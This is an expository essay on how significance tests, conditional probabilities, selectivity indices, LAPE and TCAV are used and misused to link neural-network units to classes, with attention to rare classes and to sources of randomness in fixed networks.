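# Significance tests for how neurons respond to classes: when they apply, what can replace them, and what rare classes do to the results

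## Neuron activations, classes and significance tests

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. People design the training process, but nobody decides what the numbers in the middle stand for. Interpretability researchers often try to find out by picking one spot in the network, recording the number it produces on thousands of labelled inputs, and looking at which labels go with high numbers. If the spot gives high numbers for pictures of dogs and low ones for most other things, they may call it a dog detector.

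Naming a neuron after a class makes a statistical claim, though people don't always treat it as one. The claim rests on a limited number of pictures, and some kinds of picture are far rarer than others in any collection. Significance tests are the usual way to estimate how easily chance alone would produce the neuron's apparent response to the class.

### Units, probing datasets and thresholds

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word *unit* for any part of a network that gives one number per input. That number is the unit's *activation* on the input. The simplest unit is a single neuron. A unit can also be a channel of an image network, a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at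 once. A channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, so researchers often use the average or maximum as its activation.

Researchers began using directions and autoencoder features partly because one neuron often responds to several kinds of thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this and describes the reverse engineering of a network as three steps: split it into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. Researchers hope to use such descriptions to, for example, watch an AI system for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit its internal mechanisms, or predict what it will do in untested situations. A wrong description undermines all of these uses. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives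 the example of a chest X-ray model that seems to diagnose pneumonia from a neuron for lung opacity, when the neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. A clinician who trusted the description could choose a harmful treatment.

A *probing dataset* is the set of labelled inputs on which a researcher records activations. It may be the data on which developers trained or validated the network, or a collection assembled for the purpose. A *class* is a label that an input either carries or does not. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues assembled a probing dataset with 1,197 classes and matched units to them. The class sizes are very uneven, with an average of 59,250 image samples per colour and 38 per scene. They included any label with at least 10 samples.

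Activations are continuous, so calling a unit *active* requires a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate their rule with the top 5% of a unit's activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the top 1% and reports how often a neuron exceeds that threshold on images that a generative model made to show a given concept. Zhou and colleagues use the top 0.5%, counted over every location in every image. The share of a class on which a unit is active depends on the threshold, so a figure such as 24% means little without it. A top-5% rule also makes every unit active on 5% of the inputs used to set the threshold, whatever the unit detects.

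### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A probing dataset holds 50,000 images with 1,000 class labels of unequal size. The layer under study has 512 neurons, and each neuron counts as active on the 2,500 images (5%) where its activation is highest. Class A has 50 images and class B has 5. One particular neuron is active on 12 of the 50 images of class A and on 2 of the 5 images of class B. For class A, every image in the dataset falls into one of four cells:

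| | Class A | Not class A | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron active | 12 | 2,488 | 2,500 |
| Neuron not active | 38 | 47,462 | 47,500 |
| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

Two different shares come out of this table. Down the first column, the neuron is active on 12 of the 50 images of class A:

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{A}) = 12/50 = 0.24$$

Along the first row, 12 of the 2,500 images that activate the neuron belong to class A:

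$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{active}) = 12/2{,}500 = 0.0048$$

Both numbers come from the same 12 images, but the first makes the neuron look somewhat related to class A and the second makes it look almost unrelated. (Papers call these two quantities precision and recall, but they don't all assign the names the same way.) Each should be compared with its own *base rate*, the value it would have if the neuron and the class were unrelated. The neuron is active on 5% of all images, and class A makes up 0.1% of them, so both shares are 4.8 times their base rates. The second share is small mainly because class A is rare. Even if the neuron were active on all 50 images of class A, they would make up only 2% of the images that activate it.

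So far these are facts about 50,000 particular images, and there is nothing uncertain about them. But someone who says that the neuron responds to class A usually means that it would also be active unusually often on class A images outside the dataset. The quantity of interest is therefore the fraction of all class A images on which the neuron would be active, and 0.24 is an estimate of it.

Yan and colleagues distinguish a population quantity from its estimate in their notation. They write one similarity score for the whole distribution of inputs and another, with a hat on it, for a probing dataset of independent draws from that distribution. In one simulation they set the population values themselves. Their rare class has the same frequency as class A, one input in a thousand, and their artificial neuron is active on 5% of all inputs and on 90% of the class. They drew 1,000 datasets from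 this population and measured how far several similarity scores were from the values they had set. With a real network nobody knows those values, so the likely size of the error has to be estimated from statistical theory or by resampling, and often nobody estimates it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make the same distinction for *circuits*, the sub-networks that carry out a particular task, and observe that researchers seldom report discovered circuits with any measure of uncertainty.

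### What a significance test computes

If the neuron has nothing to do with class A, each of the 50 class A images has the same 5% chance of being active as any other image, so about 2.5 of them should be active. In the dataset, 12 are. The assumption that the neuron and the class are unrelated is the *null hypothesis*, which a test uses to compute how surprising the data are. *ConceptTracer* (2026) presents a dashboard for exploring which neurons go with which concepts, and its null hypothesis is similarly that activations and labels are independent.

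The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Here that means 12 or more active images out of 50. An exact test, which adds up the probabilities of these counts instead of approximating them, gives a p-value of about 5 in a million.

Many researchers then compare the p-value with a cut-off, usually 0.05, and "reject" the null hypothesis if it falls below. A results table in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) works this way, with bold type for the neurons whose p-value is 0.05 or more. A *false positive* is a rejection when the null hypothesis is true. For class A, a cut-off of 0.05 amounts to rejecting whenever 6 or more of the 50 images are active, and a neuron with no relation to the class would get there 3.8% of the time. (Counts are whole numbers, so the rate can't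 be exactly 5%. Rejecting at 5 active images would push it to about 10%.)

Running many tests produces more false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity using a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights, so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some summaries of the model's activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. The paper points out that this is the easy case, since an ordinary correction for multiple tests should remove such false positives.

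A test can also fail to detect a real difference. *Power* is the probability that the test will reject the null hypothesis if a stated alternative is true. If the neuron's real rate on class A were 0.24, a test on 50 images would reject about 99% of the time. If the real rate were 0.10, which is still double the base rate, it would reject only about 38% of the time. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore poor evidence that a neuron doesn't respond to a class, because the class may simply have had too few images.

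The *standard error* of an estimate is a measure of how much the estimate would typically vary from one dataset to the next if the datasets were the same size. For class A the usual formula gives

$$\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76 / 50} \approx 0.06$$

and for class B, with 2 active images out of 5, the same formula gives about 0.22, more than half the estimate itself.

A *confidence interval* expresses this kind of uncertainty as a range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains it in terms of tests. Besides the base rate of 0.05, a researcher can test other possible true rates, such as 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and keep every value that gives a p-value above 0.05. These values form a 95% confidence interval, which for the neuron on class A runs from about 0.14 to 0.37. Over many datasets, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain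 the true rate, provided the assumptions hold. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. The interval excludes 0.05, in agreement with the tiny p-value, but it is more informative because it shows that true rates of 0.15 and 0.35 both fit the data reasonably well.

### What a p-value is not

The 5 in a million is calculated by assuming that the neuron is unrelated to class A (the null hypothesis), so it can't also be the probability that this is true. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, warns against reading it that way in a set of principles that the American Statistical Association approved in January 2016.

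In another invented example, a neuron is related to 10 of the 1,000 classes, and the test finds all 10. At a cut-off of 0.05, the other 990 classes can produce about 50 false positives. Most of the researcher's 60 or so "significant" classes are then wrong, even though the test limits the chance of a false positive to 5% for each unrelated class.

The p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. The neuron is active on 40% of class B and 24% of class A, but the p-value for class B is about 0.023, thousands of times larger than for class A, because class B has only five images. Suppose a very common class has 10,000 images, 560 of which activate the neuron. That is 5.6% against a base rate of 5%, a difference that hardly anyone would call a response, and the p-value is about 0.001. The common class therefore has a much smaller p-value than class B, even though its share of active images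 is by far the lowest of the three.

Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests every assumption behind it, not only the null hypothesis. The calculation for class A also assumed that the images were independent draws, and that nobody picked this neuron and this class because the p-value was small. The second assumption is hard to believe when there are 512 neurons and 1,000 classes to choose from.

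We therefore have to answer three questions before the 5 in a million means much. Do the standard tests apply, given that a trained network is fixed and always returns the same activation for the same image? If they don't, or if rejecting independence from the class was never interesting, what can replace them? And how do small classes affect the findings, when a class with five images can outrank class A because of just two of them?

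## Which conditional probability is being estimated

The example neuron is active on 24% of the class A images, but class A makes up only 0.48% of the images that activate it. Researchers report both kinds of percentage as a neuron's response to a class, as well as ratios, averages and an entropy. These measures can rank the same classes in opposite orders, so a p-value or an interval is hard to interpret until we know which measure it is for.

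### From one conditional probability to the other

For a class $C$, let $n_C$ be the class count, $n_{\text{act}}$ the number of inputs that activate the unit, and $n_{\text{both}}$ the number of inputs that belong to the class and also activate the unit. Then

$$P(\text{active} \mid C) = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_C} \qquad P(C \mid \text{active}) = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{act}}}$$

Bayes' rule converts one into the other, using the two base rates:

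$$P(C \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid C)\, P(C)}{P(\text{active})}$$

For class A this gives 0.24 × 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.0048, as before. Dividing both sides by $P(C)$ shows that the ratio to the base rate is the same whichever probability we start from:

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{active})}{P(C)} = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid C)}{P(\text{active})}$$

The ratio is 1 if the unit and the class are unrelated. Here are all three measures for the invented neuron, on class A, class B and the very common class with 10,000 images:

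| | Class A | Class B | Common class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class count | 50 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Active images | 12 | 2 | 560 |
| P(active \| class) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.056 |
| P(class \| active) | 0.0048 | 0.0008 | 0.224 |
| Ratio to base rate | 4.8 | 8 | 1.12 |

Class B ranks first and the common class last by P(active | class), but the order is reversed by P(class | active). The common class makes up over a fifth of the images that activate the neuron, but also a fifth of all images in the dataset.

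P(class | active) depends heavily on how common the class is, so it also depends on how the probing dataset was assembled. Suppose we keep the same neuron and activation threshold but use a dataset in which half the images belong to class A. The neuron should still be active on about 24% of class A images and 5% of the others, but class A would now make up 83% of the images that activate it.

The choice matters less when we compare neurons on a single class. With the top-5% rule, all 512 neurons have the same base rate, so all three measures rank them identically for class A. This no longer holds if the threshold is a fixed activation value, such as zero. A neuron that is active on every input then has a P(active | class) of 1 for every class.

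The two probabilities also have different denominators. Yan and colleagues derive error bounds that depend on the *effective sample size*, the number of inputs in the denominator, which is 50 for P(active | A) and 2,500 for P(A | active). Both estimates rest on the same 12 images, so the larger denominator helps less than it might seem to. The usual standard errors are about 0.06 for the estimate of 0.24 and 0.0014 for the estimate of 0.0048, which is at least a quarter of the estimate in each case.

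### Precision and recall

In machine learning, *recall* is the share of positive cases that are predicted to be positive, and *precision* is the share of positive predictions that are correct. To apply these terms to a neuron, we have to decide what counts as the prediction.

Recall and precision swap meanings depending on whether the neuron or the class is being predicted, so writing out the conditional probability avoids confusion. In their table of similarity scores, Yan and colleagues use the neuron to predict the class, so recall is P(active | class) and precision is P(class | active). Oikarinen and colleagues use the class label to predict whether the neuron is active, because they want to know how well an explanation accounts for the neuron's behaviour. For them, recall is P(class | active) and precision is P(active | class). Both conventions are reasonable, but they differ even though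 the same three people wrote both papers in the same year. Yan and colleagues also describe one 2014 study as using precision in one passage and recall in another.

Oikarinen and colleagues also give a small example of how each probability can mislead when used alone. Their dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet", the only label for which both probabilities are 1. But P(active | class) is also 1 for "cat", because the only cat activates the neuron, and P(class | active) is also 1 for "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal.

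One way to combine the two is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of inputs with both properties divided by the number with at least one. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". For the invented neuron and class A, IoU is 12/2,538, or 0.0047. This is almost the same as P(A | active) because class A is much smaller than the set of active images.

### Average activation and the selectivity index

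A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by averaging the activations themselves. The *class-conditional mean activation* is

$$\mu_C = \frac{1}{n_C} \sum_{x \in C} a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$. (Another option without a threshold is AUC, the chance that a random input from the class activates the unit more strongly than a random input from outside it.)

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, turned class means into a *class selectivity index*, adapted from neuroscience:

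$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean across all the other classes. If activations can't be negative, the index runs from 0, when all the class means are equal, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class. The scale is easy to misread, because an index of 0.5 means the top class has three times the average activation of the others, and 0.9 means 19 times. Picking the highest of many noisy means also biases the index upwards.

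Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would score low on the selectivity index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information. They also switched off units one at a time to measure how much the network's performance fell. Selectivity was almost uncorrelated with this damage in a small network for handwritten digits (0.095) and negatively correlated with it in networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (−0.428). So a high index is not evidence that the network relies on the unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarises later experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, in which discouraging selectivity during training could improve a network's performance.

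*CCMAS*, short for class-conditional mean activation selectivity, is nearly the same index. It can be calculated for any class A:

$$\text{CCMAS}_A = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

where $\mu_{\neg A}$ is the mean activation over all images outside class A. In a balanced dataset, CCMAS for the top class equals the selectivity index. In an unbalanced one the two can differ, because a class of 10,000 images has far more influence on an average over images than on an average over classes.

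Papers also use these names inconsistently. *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) uses the name CCMAS for the index of Morcos and colleagues. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the highest class mean with the mean of all classes, including the highest. With ten classes, a unit that is active for only one of them scores about 0.82 on this version instead of 1.

### The comparison on AlexNet

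By 2020 researchers disagreed about whether image classifiers contain "object detectors", and they were using different measures. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They kept the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, out of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They then recorded the activations of 233 units in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in the next layer, fc6, and 2,239 in the one after that, fc7.

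Gale and colleagues measured precision by taking the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and finding the largest share from any one class. This is P(class | active) with a very high activation threshold. It approximates a 2015 method in which Zhou and colleagues asked people to describe such images and called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. Gale and colleagues compared precision and CCMAS with measures from signal detection, such as the *hit rate*, which is P(active | class), and the *false-alarm rate*, which is P(active | not class).

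Precision and CCMAS made many units look highly selective. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9. But when Gale and colleagues set the threshold high enough to exclude every image from other classes, the best unit in the network detected only 8% of the images in its class. This unit had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90.

The measures also disagreed with each other. The fc7 unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 over its top 100 images. Another fc7 unit had a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among its top images. Gale and colleagues explain that many units have zero activation on most images, so their average activation outside the class is tiny. In the extreme case, a unit active on only one image gets a CCMAS of 1 for that image's class.

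Their main example is a unit in fc6 that looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of its top 60 images, 59 are Monarchs, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarchs, so the hit rate for those 60 images is only 4.75%. This is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, because a threshold that admits 60 images can't produce a hit rate above 60/1,241, or 4.83%. The stronger evidence is that Monarchs appear across the unit's whole range of activation, and that 72 of them don't activate it at all.

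Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that maximises *informedness*, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The Monarch unit reached 0.82, and they report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were false alarms. This high "false-alarm rate" is 1 − P(class | active), not the false-alarm rate they define in their methods. The latter can't be more than 0.18 here, because the hit rate is at most 1.

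Both numbers can describe the same unit because Monarchs are so rare. They make up 0.17% of the images, so a false-alarm rate of even a few per cent produces many times more false alarms than there are Monarchs. The unit therefore looks like a poor detector partly because the base rate is small. The same is true of a unit in VGG-16, another image classifier, that earlier work had labelled a bus detector. Only 45 of its top 100 images showed buses, but that is 150 times the base rate of 0.3%.

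Gale and colleagues concluded that none of these units should be called an "object detector", though they granted that what counts as one is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that a unit must have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A unit could meet this standard for Monarchs only if it were active on fewer than 0.17% of the other images.

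I would keep their conclusion about hit rates and treat the one about false alarms as a statement about P(class | active).

Later work has supported their broader complaint. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures on several image and language models and found that P(class | active) and differences in mean activation both fail basic sanity checks. But some researchers still judge units by their strongest inputs. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows a vision-language model each neuron's top images and asks it what visual feature they share.

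### Language activation probability entropy

For language models, the class is often the language of the text. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced *language activation probability entropy* (LAPE) to find neurons that respond to only one or two languages. They count a neuron as active on a token (a word or piece of a word) if its activation is above zero. For each language $k$ they estimate $p_k = P(\text{active} \mid k)$, scale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy:

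$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

Entropy is low when one or two languages dominate and highest when all have equal shares. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Spanish tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens. These rates are about 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07 when scaled to sum to 1. Their entropy, LAPE, is 0.51, and the maximum for three languages is 1.10.

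The scaling changes what the numbers measure. If every language has the same number of tokens, $p'_k$ equals P(language $k$ | active) by Bayes' rule. Tang and colleagues used 100 million Wikipedia tokens for each language, so their entropy describes the mix of languages among the tokens that activate a neuron.

Scaling also removes the overall level of activity, so a neuron that is active on 0.6%, 0.05% and 0.05% of tokens gets the same LAPE as the one above. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and assign a neuron to a language only if $p_k$ exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, that percentile was 0.515, and this method picked out about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons.

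The counts per language add up to 34,527, counting a neuron once for each language it is "specific" to. English has only 836 neurons, while each of the other six languages has about 5,000 or 6,000.

Other researchers have used the same method with different cut-offs. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) takes the lowest 1% to 5%, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the lowest 5% over a different set of 12 languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to code models, with activity thresholds of 0.531 and 0.554.

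The choice of languages can matter as much as the cut-off. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that LAPE depends on which languages are included. If the invented Spanish neuron is also active on 60% of Portuguese tokens and 60% of Italian tokens, LAPE calculated over Spanish, Portuguese and Italian rises from 0.51 to the maximum of 1.10, and the same neuron no longer looks specific to any language.

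Mondal and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need a set of languages. As printed, it is the share of a neuron's activations in a language that exceed the 90th percentile of those same activations. That share is about 10% for every neuron, so the score can't rank them.

The definition of "active" is another weak point. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LAPE misses the difference when a neuron's activations for two languages are clearly different but all above zero, or all below it. Its alternative measures how much the full distributions of activations overlap between languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, overriding the neurons that LAPE had assigned to English did not measurably damage the model's English, while overriding those chosen by overlap damaged it a lot. Tang and colleagues had speculated that English needs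 few neurons because it dominates the training data, but this result suggests that LAPE may instead miss many English neurons.

When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons they had selected for one language, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language and usually not in others. But the effect doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) switched off the neurons that LAPE had selected for Vietnamese in a smaller LLaMA-2 model, and its accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 36.0%. Mondal and colleagues got mixed results in Llama 3.1, where accuracy on a Vietnamese reasoning task hardly changed but exact matches on Hindi question answering fell from 38% to 23%.

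A class may also be narrower than its label suggests. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, ran LAPE on the same Hindi sentences in their native script and in Latin letters, and got almost completely different sets of neurons. In that case, a probability estimated as P(active | Hindi) is closer to P(active | Hindi in its native script).

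When selecting neurons with LAPE, Tang and colleagues treat the estimated probabilities as exact and attach no interval or test to the ranking. With 100 million tokens per language, the error would be tiny if the tokens were independent draws, but neighbouring tokens come from the same documents, so the error may be larger. Later studies can have much less data; the overlap method used 100,000 tokens per language. Some neurons near the cut-off might cross it if the probabilities were estimated from new documents, and the published list doesn't show which ones. The rule also takes the lowest 1% in any network, so it would still supply about 23,000 candidates in a model of that size if all the differences between languages were noise.

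## What is random when the network is fixed

The p-value of 5 in a million for class A is a probability, so something has to vary by chance for it to mean anything. A neuron in a trained network gives the same number every time we show it the same image. Significance tests can still apply to trained networks, but the chance variation has to come from something other than the neuron's response to a given image.

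### The argument from determinism

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. A trained network has fixed weights, so the same input always produces the same activation.
2. The probing dataset is fixed too.
3. Nothing in the analysis therefore varies by chance. Anyone who repeats it will count 12 active images out of 50 for class A.
4. A p-value describes how often chance would produce such a result. Without chance, there is no p-value.

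Step 1 is correct, except for the few networks that deliberately add randomness when they run and tiny numerical differences between machines. But it does little to support the conclusion. An opinion poll has the same structure. Even if every voter would give the same answer if asked again, the poll still has a margin of error, because the pollster could have phoned different voters.

Step 2 is true only after someone has collected the dataset. Another 50 images of class A from the same source might have given 9 active images, or 15. Step 3 follows if "repeating the analysis" means running the same code on the same files, but not if the claim is also about images outside the dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the object of study as the network together with a distribution of inputs. The network is deterministic, so the randomness comes from drawing inputs from that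 distribution.

Step 4 is correct and useful, since it obliges anyone who reports a p-value to say what could have turned out differently. There are four main candidates:

| Source of chance | How to repeat it | What the result is then about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which inputs were drawn | Collect new inputs from the same source | How this unit behaves on inputs from that source |
| Which labels the inputs received | Relabel the inputs, or hand out the labels at random | Whether labels and activations go together in this dataset |
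| Random choices inside the analysis | Rerun it with new random choices | Whether the analysis gives a stable answer on this dataset |
| The training run | Train the network again | What networks trained this way tend to contain |

Labels can vary because people make mistakes and disagree. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), two people judged whether the sentences in each set of ten shared a pattern. They disagreed on 8% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, and on 38% of the sets of random sentences.

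Labels can also be a more artificial source of randomness. A permutation test keeps every image and activation fixed and calculates how often randomly reassigned labels would produce an association at least as strong as the observed one. This requires no images outside the dataset, so it works even if we fully accept steps 2 and 3.

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, made a calculation of this kind for small networks that sorted 500 artificial patterns into ten classes of 50. They counted a neuron as selective if its activations for one class didn't overlap with its activations for the others. If the neuron ranked the patterns at random, the chance that one given class would take all 50 top places is

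$$1 \Big/ \binom{500}{50} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-70}$$

(The paper prints 10⁻⁷¹, which is ten times too small.)

In the same study, the number of selective neurons also varied widely between training runs. Gale, Martin and Bowers trained their standard network 220 times and found between 8 and 34 selective neurons, with a mean of 18.44 and a standard deviation of 4.55. With 20% *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, the mean over 310 networks was 16.13. The difference between the means is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be noise. But if the counts are roughly normally distributed, someone who trained one network each way would have found more selective neurons with dropout about a third of the time.

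Sparse autoencoders have their own training runs, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that some of their features reappear much more reliably than others when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Some of the unstable features still help to reconstruct the network's activity. But a precise estimate of P(active | class) for one feature doesn't show whether the next autoencoder will have that feature. For claims about a training method, each trained network counts as only one observation, however many images we show it.

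### What TCAV's test covers

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, has a significance test based on random choices inside the analysis. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it to measure how much a "concept" such as stripes affects a prediction such as "zebra". It works as follows:

1. Collect images that show stripes, and a batch of random images. Some of the experiments used only 30 images of a concept.
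2. Record the activations in one layer and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the *concept activation vector*, $v$.
3. For each zebra image $x$, calculate how the network's output for "zebra" would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction $v$. This is the *sensitivity*, $S(x)$.
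4. Report the share of zebra images whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra images}}$$

The score is the share of a class's inputs with positive sensitivity, just as P(active | class) is the share that activate the unit. A score near 0.5 suggests that stripes have no consistent effect on the prediction.

Any set of images produces some vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a cut-off divided by two to correct for testing two hypotheses. For $s$ runs with mean score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $d$, the test is based on

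$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{d / \sqrt{s}}$$

The striped images, the zebra images and the network are the same in every run. A small p-value therefore means that the average score over batches of random images isn't 0.5, given these stripes and these zebras. It gives no margin of error for a new set of zebras. (That part is easy to add. A score of 0.7 on 50 zebra images has a standard error of about 0.065 for a given vector.)

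More runs alone can also make the p-value small. Suppose the mean score is 0.52 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 (invented numbers). The p-value is about 0.54 after 10 runs, 0.048 after 100, and 0.00001 after 500, even though the mean is still 0.52 and no zebra images have been added. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, confirm that the variance of the mean score falls in proportion to $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of runs. Enough runs will therefore make the result statistically significant unless the long-run average is exactly 0.5.

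Even a meaningless concept is unlikely to average exactly 0.5. Suppose we replace the striped photographs with 50 arbitrary ones. Their average activations will differ a little from those of images in general, and because every run uses the same 50, all the vectors will tend to lean the same way. The analysis by Wenkmann and Garreau also holds the concept images fixed, and assumes that the vector settles on a fixed direction as the number of random images grows. Nothing makes that direction neutral for zebras. A meaningless concept can therefore get consistent scores from run to run, which is the mistake the test was supposed to catch. Catching it requires changing the concept images too, for example by scoring many arbitrary sets of photographs.

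The test also measures error from the random images but ignores error from the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples, while random images take almost no effort to get. I expect the 50 concept images are the bigger source of error in many cases.

Researchers disagree about how to divide the random images among runs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding images to each run makes the vector more stable but often stops reducing the variance of the score. Some zebra images have a sensitivity near zero, so a small change in the vector can flip its sign. They recommend many runs with a modest number of images in each. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that smaller runs have noisier vectors, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5.

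In the statistical model that Schnoor and colleagues use for a single image, if the true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when all the examples go into one vector, the estimated sensitivity is positive with probability 0.98. If we split the examples into 25 runs, each vector's standard error is five times larger and the probability falls to 0.66. The quantity that TCAV compares with 0.5 therefore depends on the batch size as well as on the network. Schnoor and colleagues propose using all the examples for one vector and replacing the positive-or-not count with a smooth score, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about half.

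### When the dataset is the whole population

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know about the inputs at hand, for example, which images in a particular archive activate a neuron. In that case the share of class A images that activate the neuron is exactly 0.24, with no sampling error. A test that treats the images as a sample is about a wider population, which the researcher isn't studying.

There is an intermediate case, in which the population is finite and the researcher has looked at part of it. If $N$ images of the class exist and we draw $n$ of them at random, the standard error becomes

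$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $p$ is the share that are active. The second factor is the *finite-population correction*. For class A, with 50 images and no correction, the standard error is about 0.060. If the population has 1,300 class A images, the correction lowers it only to 0.059. If there are 200, it falls to 0.052, and if the 50 images are all there are, it is zero. The correction therefore matters only when the dataset contains a large part of the population.

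Gale, Martin and Bowers see an advantage in studying artificial networks because researchers can show a network every input in a small artificial dataset. Neuroscientists who found a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston had shown the patient only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that 50 to 150 others would also have activated it. Gale and colleagues add that it is up to experimenters and reviewers to decide which inputs are reasonable to test.

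That decision is not simple, even for their own data. They describe the 500 patterns as all the possible ones, but they made each by filling part of a template with random bits, and this method could produce far more. Their counts are therefore exact for the 500 patterns but only estimates for the full set the method could produce.

The AlexNet comparison in the previous section has a similar ambiguity. The 1,241 Monarch photographs were all the Monarchs in the training set that AlexNet classified correctly, so a hit rate for that group is exact. But they are a poor sample of Monarch photographs in general, because AlexNet had trained on all of them and misclassified photographs were left out. A finite-population correction does not account for either problem.

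### Which population the result applies to

Standard errors cover only new samples from the same source. Results can change much more when the source changes.

Bolukbasi and colleagues fed BERT sentences from four collections and looked at the ones that activated each neuron most. On 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in layer 12 were questions about the meaning of songs. On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. On sentences from online novels, they described people taking objects out of coats and briefcases, or handing them over. A researcher with only the Quora questions would have had plenty of data for labelling the neuron as one that responds to questions about song meanings, but that label does not fit the top sentences from Wikipedia or the novels.

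Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. A simple classifier could use BERT's activations to tell which collection a sentence came from, so each collection seems to occupy its own region of activation space. The sentences at the far end of one region don't have to resemble those at the far end of another.

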